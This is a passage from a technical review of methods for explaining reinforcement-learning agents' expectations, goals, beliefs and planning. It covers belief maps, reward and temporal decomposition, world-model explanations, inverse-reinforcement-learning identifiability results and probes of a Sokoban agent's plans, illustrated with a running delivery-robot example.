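The difference matters to a designer considering raising the penalty for a broken parcel to 25. The corridor would then be worth 4 according to the first robot's expectations, less than the street's 4.75, but still 7 according to the second robot's. The designer would also want to know that the second robot has never seen a parcel break in the corridor.

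In larger problems, the values of many states can reveal more than a single value does. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent to play Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game. They then edited single features of the game's state and observed how the agent's value estimate changed. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of 3,483 test states the value was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe than with only one or neither. The estimates therefore reflect this requirement as well as the fact that diamonds are good.

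The values also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of games by walking into lava. In about 72% of these cases, its value estimate was negative just before it did so. Few rewards remained late in the game, and losing health reduced the score, but dying in lava carried no penalty. When the researchers trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped. This fits their explanation, although the penalty would probably have discouraged the behaviour whatever its cause.

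This kind of probing has limits. The diamond states came from the moment just before the agent collected a diamond, so they show that the values reflect a reward one step away, not what the agent expects in the distant future. A person also had to think of each rule before testing it. No edit of this kind could distinguish the two delivery robots, because their values are the same in every state.

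### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected future while the agent learns. For every state $s$ and action $a$, a belief map $H(s,a)$ holds a list with one entry for each state-action pair that might come later. Let $e_{s,a}$ be a list with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, the belief map gets a matching update:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\eta\big[e_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

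This is the Q-learning rule with a count of visits in place of the reward. It counts the current state-action pair once and adds the visits expected from the next state onward, discounted by $\gamma$.

The map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward gives the Q-value back:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{x,b}H(s,a)[x,b]\,R(x,b)$$

Here $x$ and $b$ run over all states and actions. The proof is by induction. If the map and the Q-values all start at zero, the equation holds at first. Now suppose it holds before some update. Multiplying the updated map by the rewards and adding up gives

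$$(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\big]$$

which is exactly the new Q-value, so the equation still holds. The argument requires the reward to depend only on the state and the action.

Another version updates once at the end of each episode, and two trips are enough to check it by hand. Suppose the delivery robot's map records only "on time" and "damaged", everything starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first parcel arrives on time and intact, which raises "on time" to 0.1 and the Q-value to 1. The second arrives on time but broken, for a total reward of 0. This raises "on time" to 0.19 and "damaged" to 0.1, and the Q-value falls to 0.9, which equals 10 × 0.19 − 10 × 0.1.

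Consistency alone doesn't make a map correct, since a map with 0.9 and 0.2 and a map with 0.7 and 0 are both consistent with a Q-value of 7. The belief map is the right one because it learns from the same experiences as the Q-value and gives each the same weight.

Yau and colleagues say that the map has to be learned alongside the agent, which is slightly too strong. The map never influences the agent's choices, so a developer who had kept every transition in order, along with the learning rates, could replay the updates later and get the same map. An explanation based on the replayed map would be post-hoc, but it would depend entirely on the training record.

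Once learning has converged, the belief map has the same form as an occupancy frequency:

$$H(s,a)[x,b]=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=x,\,a_t=b\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a)$$

Occupancy frequencies and belief maps are both discounted counts of future visits, and both give a value when multiplied by the rewards. An occupancy frequency takes its probabilities from the explainer's model, while a belief map takes them from the agent's experience. The two agree for the first delivery robot, and for the second, the difference between them shows how its training was unusual. The belief map isn't a new quantity. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives nearly the same formula for the successor representation, which describes a state by the expected discounted visits to the states that follow it. Yau and colleagues added the guarantee that the map matches the Q-values the agent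 learned.

The guarantee fails for deep networks. They start from random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree before training begins. Starting them in agreement wouldn't restore the guarantee, because each update to a network also changes its estimates for other states, and two separate networks will change in different ways. Yau and colleagues still found the deep versions informative, although some of the maps were noticeably fuzzier. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and make harmful corrections.

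The size of a belief map is another obstacle. In one test, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the researchers divided the possible situations into 162 states with two actions each. That makes 324 Q-values, but a full belief map has 324², or 104,976, entries. They suggest mapping a small set of concepts instead of states, so that the explanation for a chess program's move could be that the program expects to pin a piece later.

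### What the maps showed

A simplified game of blackjack best demonstrates the difference between expectation and forecast. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. They placed each agent's belief map beside a simulation of what the agent would actually do when it held 7 and the dealer showed 5.

The badly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust after taking a card, and this agent stopped drawing cards too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the busts it expected must come from later cards. An explainer with the correct odds could show that stopping early was a mistake. The belief map also shows that the agent overestimated its risk of going bust, which suggests that the developer should look at the training data. But the comparison covers only two agents and one starting hand, and the researchers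 didn't correct the data to see whether the agent would then draw more cards. A table of explanation methods in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) lists no user study for belief maps.

In the pole-balancing task, the forecast and the expectation differed even though nothing had gone wrong in training. The simulator has no randomness, so simulations from the same start always follow the same path, but the belief map was spread over many more states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent's input includes only which of the 162 states it is in, not its exact position and speed, so the input isn't enough to determine which path it is on.

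An explainer can also use belief maps to answer "why not?" questions. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another shows which states the agent expects to visit more often after one action than after the other. For a simulated taxi, this revealed two equally good routes and showed that one inferior action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. An explainer with the policy and a correct model could have found all of this by simulation, so the map was convenient here but not essential.

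### Splitting the value by type of reward

A full belief map contains more than most people want to know. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$, such as punctuality or damage. The separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value, and each has its own update:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\eta\big[r_c+\gamma Q_c(s',a^+)-Q_c(s,a)\big],\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

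The update for every type of reward has to use the same next action $a^+$, the one that is best overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, if the values are stored in a table, each $Q_c$ then converges to the correct value for the optimal policy.

An earlier algorithm calculated the value for each reward type as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that type alone. This worked badly in a small grid world, where the agent stood directly below a treasure and kept driving into a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would go back for some gold, and its value for treasure as if it would take the treasure. Driving into the wall seemed to keep both rewards available, so the agent kept doing it and collected neither.

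For the delivery robots, the split is enough to expose the difference in training:

| | Corridor: punctuality | Corridor: damage | Street: punctuality | Street: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 9 | −2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Training with padded parcels | 7 | 0 | 6 | −0.5 |

The two robots need opposite explanations for choosing the corridor. The first accepts more damage in return for punctuality, while the second faces no trade-off because it expects the corridor to be better for both.

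Juozapaitis and colleagues also shorten these comparisons. They add up the chosen action's disadvantages, then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total. For the first robot, punctuality alone is enough, because the corridor's advantage of 3 there outweighs its disadvantage of 1.5 in damage. For the second robot the set is empty, so the user can tell that the corridor has no disadvantages by the agent's estimates. Khan and colleagues' method is stricter because it assumes the worst about everything it leaves out, and Juozapaitis and colleagues note that this makes its explanations longer.

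The split needs little extra computation, but the developer has to divide the reward into meaningful types before training and show them to the agent separately. In Lunar Lander, the split revealed that the agent's decisions near the landing pad depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Someone with the policy, a simulator and the separate rewards could calculate how much each reward contributes to the finished policy's value, although Juozapaitis and colleagues believe that only their approach could have revealed the agent's reliance on shaping rewards.

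The second discovery did require the agent's own estimates. One version of the agent expected large positive totals even though rewards could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the optimizer, which had produced small positive estimates early in training that later updates amplified. A correct model of the environment would not contain such values, so an explainer who relied on such a model would never have seen them.

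### Splitting the value by time

A value can also hide when the rewards will come. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The two figures are close, but they stand for very different futures:

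| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner.

Their method makes the agent's network output such a list in place of a single value. The list has an entry for each of the next $N$ rewards, $q_0$ to $q_{N-1}$, and a last entry, $q_N$, for everything after them. During training, each entry moves towards a target taken from the next state, where every reward is one step nearer:

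$$q_0\to r,\qquad q_i\to\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a^*)\ \text{ for }1\le i<N,\qquad q_N\to\gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a^*)+q_N(s',a^*)\big]$$

where $a^*$ is the action whose entries have the largest sum. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The reverse doesn't work, since many lists have the same sum. Towers and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained a network only to get the total right, and its entries did not converge to the correct ones. This is the same reason that consistency can't guarantee a correct belief map.

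The method was tested on Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps and was confident about the first two, while its later predictions were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, comparing "fire" with "do nothing" showed that waiting would delay a reward but have no lasting effect. Separating expected rewards by time step also makes feature attribution more precise. In Breakout, a reward expected at the next step depended mostly on the ball, while one expected 40 steps later depended more on the bricks.

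The agents with the longer output learned from finished agents rather than from scratch. Their training took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and they processed about 10% fewer steps per second than the old agents. The explanations describe the new agent, so they may not hold for the old one. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 to the old ones' 387 in Breakout and 2,756 to 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man, so they had probably learned something different. Even if the scores were identical, the new agent's expectations would come partly from its own training.

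Towers had earlier tried to extract information about the future from trained agents without retraining them. An algorithm divided an agent's play into "skills", but most of these had no characteristic sequence of actions, unlike the skills that a person had labelled by hand. People still preferred videos based on the algorithm's skills to pictures that highlighted important pixels. Towers concluded that information a network was never trained to represent is hard to extract and hard to verify.

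How much detail to record depends on what the developer wants to distinguish. All the delivery robots' rewards come at the end of the trip, so splitting their values by time would not separate them:

| Record | Normal training | Padded parcels | Numbers kept for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Split by time | 0, …, 0, 7 | 0, …, 0, 7 | $N+1$ |
| Split by reward type | 9 and −2 | 7 and 0 | One for each type |
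| Belief map | 0.9 on time, 0.2 damaged | 0.7 on time, 0 damaged | One for each state-action pair |

### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train extra models beside the agent to learn how strongly each source of reward affects different parts of the environment. The agent can use almost any learning algorithm, provided the explainer can watch its training. Each influence predictor sees only one source of reward $c$ and ignores the sign:

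$$U_c(s,a)=|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the explainer generates the agent's path and one that starts by going up, then compares the average influence of each source along the two paths. A template turns the result into a sentence, for example that going up passes close to the stairs and going down is safer. The method requires a simulator or a world model as well as the predictors.

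Because the formula takes a maximum, a predictor for the stairs calculates what would happen if the agent headed for them as directly as possible, which a sensible agent would never do. Its value therefore shows how near the danger is, not the agent's estimate of its chance of falling. This is useful, but it isn't part of the agent's Q-value. When the researchers subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones and picked the action with the highest result, it matched the agent's choice only 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong.

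In a more complicated test in Crafter, 15 predictors were trained with a different method, which followed the agent's own behaviour. Their combined values differed from the agent's by an average of only 3.13% over nine runs. This is much better evidence that the predictors can account for an agent's values, although all nine runs used the same agent on the same map.

The user study took place in the simpler environment. It asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal, with different coloured shapes along the two routes. The first round ensured that everyone guessed wrong, so that they had something to learn. These are the shares who then predicted both remaining rounds correctly:

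| Explanation | Both correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 66.7% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The influence explanations also showed people which shapes were dangerous, which was what they needed to know. A sentence taken from the reward function, such as "blue squares subtract a point", might have helped just as much without requiring access to the agent's training.

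### Asking the agent's own world model

Some agents learn an explicit world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to train their policy. An explainer can use this model to generate the agent's expected future directly. DreamerV3, for example, trains its policy on futures that its world model predicts, so these predictions help shape the policy even when they are wrong. If the delivery robot that trained on padded parcels had a world model, the model would predict that no parcel breaks in the corridor. Although this forecast would be poor, it would accurately show what the robot had learned.

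*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* adds a second model that runs backwards to the agent's world model. When a user wanted a different action, the world model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that should have come before that one. The user can compare this picture with the real scene to see what the agent was missing. The reverse model learns from the same experience as the world model, in the opposite order. Each has 25 million parameters, so adding the reverse model roughly doubles the total size, and the developer has to add it during training.

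In the test, agents followed invented coffee recipes in a version of Crafter. The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded the agent's failure. Seventy people watched the recordings and tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the recording and snapshots from it. The difference was significant for all four changes. The hardest to identify was the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, which 27% identified with the pictures and 3% without.

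An explainer with only the policy and an accurate model of the altered kitchen couldn't have produced these pictures, because that model doesn't include the objects' original positions. But each agent knew only one kitchen, so the pictures mostly showed that kitchen's usual layout. Participants could solve the task by spotting what had changed, and a photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. The study didn't test this.

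An agent trained in many kitchens would be a harder case, because there would be no single layout to memorize. The reverse model can only generate states like those in its training data, and world models tend not to retain parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. The reverse model is also trained only to reconstruct what came before, so the agent might not choose the user's action in the generated state. A developer could test this by running the policy on that state and checking which action it picks.

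## What behaviour alone reveals about goals, beliefs and planning

Belief maps and world models come from inside an agent or from its training, and many observers have access to neither. A company watching a competitor's delivery robot sees only where it goes, and people are in much the same position when they try to work out what someone else wants. Even an observer who knew the complete policy and could predict every move couldn't settle some questions about the agent's goals and beliefs, though other questions are easier to answer than they look.

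### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. It normally assumes that the agent chooses well, perhaps with occasional random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. They have people in mind, who make systematic mistakes, but the mathematics applies to any agent. In their notation, a planner is a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. The pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner:

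$$\text{for all }\pi\text{ and }R\text{ there is a }p\text{ such that }p(R)=\pi$$

The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward.

For the delivery robot that always takes the corridor, at least three accounts fit:

| Planner | On time | Damaged | Corridor's value | Street's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the route with the highest value | 10 | −10 | 7 | 5.5 |
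| Takes the route with the lowest value | −10 | 10 | −7 | −5.5 |
| Takes the corridor whatever the reward | Any | Any | Any | Any |

The second robot wants parcels to arrive late and broken, and is as bad as possible at getting what it wants. No record of the robot's trips would count against this account, absurd as it sounds. Watching the robot at other sites wouldn't help either, because minimising a negated reward always gives the same choice as maximising the original reward. The third account would fail if the robot ever took the street, but a longer rule, such as "take the corridor unless it is crowded", would then fit.

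The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred goal. Suppose another company wants to serve the robot's goals, and both $R$ and $-R$ remain possible. Whatever policy $\pi$ the company adopts, its loss under $R$ and its loss under $-R$ add up to a fixed amount:

$$\big(\max V_R-V_R^\pi\big)+\big(V_R^\pi-\min V_R\big)=\max V_R-\min V_R$$

At least one loss must therefore be half this amount or more. For the two routes, the total is 1.5. Taking the corridor loses nothing under $R$ but 1.5 under $-R$, while tossing a coin loses 0.75 either way. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

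### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they show in two steps that preferring simple pairs doesn't single out the true one.

First, anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy with one short extra instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, anyone who has the policy can build three pairs from it with a few more short instructions:

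- a planner that always returns this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes whatever earns most immediately, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
- the second pair with both signs reversed, so that the planner takes whatever earns least

All three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. According to the second, the delivery robot enters the corridor because it likes entering the corridor. Reversing both signs in the true pair also takes only a few symbols, so an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether the robot wants its parcels whole or broken.

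These proofs assume a programming language in which the few operations involved are short. In a contrived language, the true pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any reasonable account of a person's goals is considerably more complex than the three artificial pairs, in which case simplicity would count against it. An account of human bias would have to include, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, and why it influences them more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

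The result may be less discouraging for a robot that really plans. The shortest program that produces a large policy might well run value iteration on a reward function. An observer who found that program could identify the planner and the reward from it, even though the artificial pairs are almost as short. But the shortest program may not work the way the robot does.

### Assumptions that narrow down the goal

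An observer can infer more about an agent's goals by assuming something about how those goals lead to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation can't supply them. They point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. A user who proposes a desire for a policy graph also relies on one.

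*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much behaviour reveals about an agent's goals under the usual assumptions. The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. An optimal delivery robot would take the street if the penalty for damage were more than twice the reward for punctuality, so an observer who sees it take the corridor learns only that the penalty is at most twice the reward.

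Another common assumption is that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The agent's mistakes are then informative, because it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. With values of 7 and 5.5, such a robot takes the corridor on 82% of trips, and an observer can calculate the difference of 1.5 from that percentage. If the robot earns $r$ for a punctual parcel and loses $d$ for a damaged one, then $0.3r-0.15d=1.5$. The true values, $r=10$ and $d=10$, satisfy this equation, but so do $r=5$ and $d=0$. Observing the robot at a second site can distinguish these two cases. If the corridor there breaks only 10% of parcels, the difference between the routes is $0.3r-0.05d$, which is 2.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that reduces the ambiguity by combining environments in this way.

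The inference is only as good as the assumption behind it. Suppose the robot sends ordinary parcels through the corridor and fragile ones, which are one parcel in ten, by the street. An observer who can't see which parcels are fragile would treat the street trips as mistakes and conclude that the corridor is worth 2.2 points more for every parcel. It is actually worth 1.5 more for ordinary parcels and 1.5 less for fragile ones. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour can be free of errors like this, so they calculate which errors each assumption tolerates. Researchers have also tried to learn the assumption from data, but met serious practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that methods based on behaviour alone can't avoid strong assumptions.

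### What the agent would do somewhere new

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent always does what it believes is best, may still not know what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines whether such an observer can predict the agent's choice in a new environment. The paper assumes that the agent is grounded in its training environment, which means that its own model of the world correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. The observer also sees the results of every decision in training, including those the agent tried only while exploring.

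In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and tries to make as many patients as possible healthy. Health also depends on blood pressure, which is good in 40% of patients. The underlying equations in the paper give these results in training:

| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Good, healthy | 20% | 40% |
| Good, ill | 20% | 0% |
| Poor, healthy | 20% | 20% |
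| Poor, ill | 40% | 40% |

Treatment B leaves 60% of patients healthy and treatment A leaves 40%, so the agent chooses B. A hospital then wants to use the agent for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. At first sight, the agent should still choose B, because all patients with good blood pressure were healthy after B, but only half were after A.

But patients whose blood pressure is good without the drug may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness. The training results show what happens to those 40%, but not what would happen to the other 60% if a drug improved their blood pressure. Either treatment could leave anywhere from none to all of that 60% healthy, so the total is between 20% and 80% for A and between 40% and 100% for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

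Bellot and colleagues give two world models that reproduce the table exactly. When everyone's blood pressure is good, A leaves 20% healthy and B 80% in the first model, so an agent with that model would choose B. In the second, A leaves 80% healthy and B 40%, so the agent would choose A. B's advantage according to the agent's model could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

The general theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In the simplest case, where the agent chooses without first seeing anything about the patient, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

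$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb E_d[Y\mid z]\;-\;\Big(P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]+1-P_{d^*}(z)\Big)>0$$

Here $z$ is the condition that the new environment imposes, $P_d(z)$ is how often it occurred in training under decision $d$, and $Y$ is the outcome, between 0 and 1. The first term is the least that $d$ could achieve, and the bracket is the most that $d^*$ could. The criterion is easier to meet if $z$ was common in training. Suppose 90% of patients started with good blood pressure and, as before, all of these were healthy after B and half after A. Then B would leave at least 90% of patients healthy and A at most 55%, so the observer could rule out A.

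More training environments narrow the range, and knowledge about causes can too. If the observer knew that the agent saw no hidden differences between patients with good and poor blood pressure, the answer for the medical AI would be B, by 100% to 50%. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its earlier behaviour can't rule out any decision.

Relaxing these generous assumptions widens the range. Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's model to be slightly wrong about the training environment, by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions. B's advantage could then be as low as −0.55 instead of −0.4. If the agent pursues a substitute for health that is present in at least 90% of healthy patients, the limit falls to −0.64. But these limits allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived.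 A trained system probably favours some models over others, so its choices may be more predictable in practice than the theorem guarantees.

Some beliefs can hardly be inferred from behaviour. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the same person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, however an agent behaves, it could believe that its decisions are fair in this sense. They conclude that nobody could show from behaviour alone that an agent intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair.

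### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The delivery robot pursues one goal and makes one choice, so its policy contains very little information about the site. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about...*, an informal account of a mathematical paper, gives a formula for the amount. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for state-dependent rewards contains $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits of information about the environment, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so nobody could reconstruct it from such a policy.

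The situation changes if the agent accepts goals as instructions and is good at many of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of such an agent determines a model of its environment. A goal in their theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment has to be finite, with fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other and see which state it is in. An observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

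$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer gets these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. Imagine a delivery robot that takes instructions and has a green and a red light, and treat a trip through the corridor as a single step. The observer asks it to do one of two things:

1. Flash green, then make ten trips through the corridor and arrive on time on at most $k$ of them.
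2. Flash red, then make ten trips through the corridor and arrive on time on more than $k$ of them.

A good agent picks the more likely outcome, so its first flash is red if more than $k$ of the ten trips are likely to be punctual and green if at most $k$ are. If each trip along the corridor is punctual with probability 0.9, the chance of more than 8 punctual trips is 0.74, so the robot flashes red for $k=8$. The chance of at most 9 is 0.65, so it flashes green for $k=9$. Before the robot makes any trips, the observer can work out the probability by raising $k$ until the colour changes and dividing that $k$ by ten, which gives 0.9.

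This method could also distinguish two robots with identical Q-values, one trained under normal conditions and the other trained while the corridor was busy and the parcels were padded. The second robot expects to be punctual with probability 0.7, so it would change colour at 7 instead of 9. Richens and colleagues also give the variant of the theorem that this requires, which assumes that the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. The observer then recovers the agent's beliefs instead of the facts. But neither delivery robot accepts instructions, so the method can't be used on them.

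Each attempt uses up two sub-goals, and the first action uses one more. Depth 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that never does worse than the best possible, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{50\times1}}=0.1$$

The bound is loose here. A perfect agent would change its answer at 12 or 13 out of 25, which gives an error of only 0.02. Rare events are more of a problem. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, a perfect agent with 25 attempts would bet that it would never happen, just as it would if the transition were impossible. So an agent can be excellent at such goals without knowing about an accident that happens once in a hundred trips.

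The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate outcomes reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. An agent with such a policy only has to know which action is most likely to work, not the probability that it will.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. Their average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as they learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a real robot would face far more than 20 states.

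### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always gives the same answer to the same question. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate then has to be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, and for a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures, the bound on the error rises from 0.1 to 0.18.

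Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough, in which each goal offers only two sequences, such as arriving on time several times in a row or arriving late once. A robot that knows trips along the corridor are on time 90% of the time should prefer 21 punctual trips in a row to one late trip, but not 22, because $0.9^{21}\approx0.109$ and $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$, and the chance of a late trip is 0.1. A robot that believes the figure is 70% should switch to the late trip when the run is longer than 3.

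The theorem holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in, although an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could hardly learn its surroundings. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the attempts, and only its first action requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, not to what the agent sees, so an agent that is competent at them must know the true probabilities, however it came by them. Cifuentes points out that this requirement disappears if the goals refer to observations, and that the result might fail if the goals had deadlines.

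### How the theorems fit together

At first sight, these results conflict. One group of researchers proves that behaviour is compatible with any goal, and another that behaviour determines a whole model of the world. They start from different information:

| Result | What the observer knows or assumes | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The policy and the environment | Nothing about the reward |
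| Skalse and Abate | The policy, the environment and how rewards lead to actions | A range of reward functions |
| Bellot and colleagues | The goal, the results of every decision in training, and that the agent optimises and is grounded | A range of choices in a new environment |
| Richens and colleagues | The policy for many known goals, and that the agent is competent at them | The transition probabilities, within a margin |

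Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two determine the third, at least roughly. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their own method finds the environment. All three assume that the agent is competent, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann remove. If the robot with the lights always picked the less likely option, an observer who thought it competent would misread every flash. Checking its competence isn't straightforward, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, which an observer can't work out without knowing the environment.

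The medical AI doesn't contradict the theorem about world models. Transition probabilities show how often a treatment leaves patients with both good blood pressure and good health, but not whether one causes the other, and the agent's choice for patients on the new drug depends on that causal link. Richens and colleagues similarly observe that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

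### Does the agent plan?

An agent's policy can contain a world model even if the agent doesn't use it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An enormous table of answers copied from a planning agent would produce the same behaviour without planning. Researchers have had to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a neural network that learned by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game, but it behaves as if it plans. It outperforms agents that search with an explicit model, and it solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. Bush and colleagues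 regard this evidence as inconclusive, because a complicated set of learned habits might produce the same behaviour.

They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for such sequences, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction, and another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board, so most of the information must have come from the network rather than the probes' own calculations.

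Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate. In some levels the agent first planned a short route that was blocked by a wall, then replaced it with a longer one. This is the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but it is weaker than the other evidence because it consists of selected examples.

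The researchers then changed the plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally it chose the short one. They altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route counted as ones it would never use, and marked only the first step of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered:

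| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random change of similar size | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change of similar size | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent worked out the rest of the long route itself, which suggests that the researchers had changed a plan and not just the next move. The effects of the random changes varied widely, so the comparison is clearest for the agent's route and for boxes in the third layer.

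Richens and colleagues argue that it is circular to use such experiments as proof of a causal world model, because an agent must already have one to respond sensibly to a change in its internal picture of the world. This concern applies less to whether the agent acts on its plans, which the experiment tests directly.

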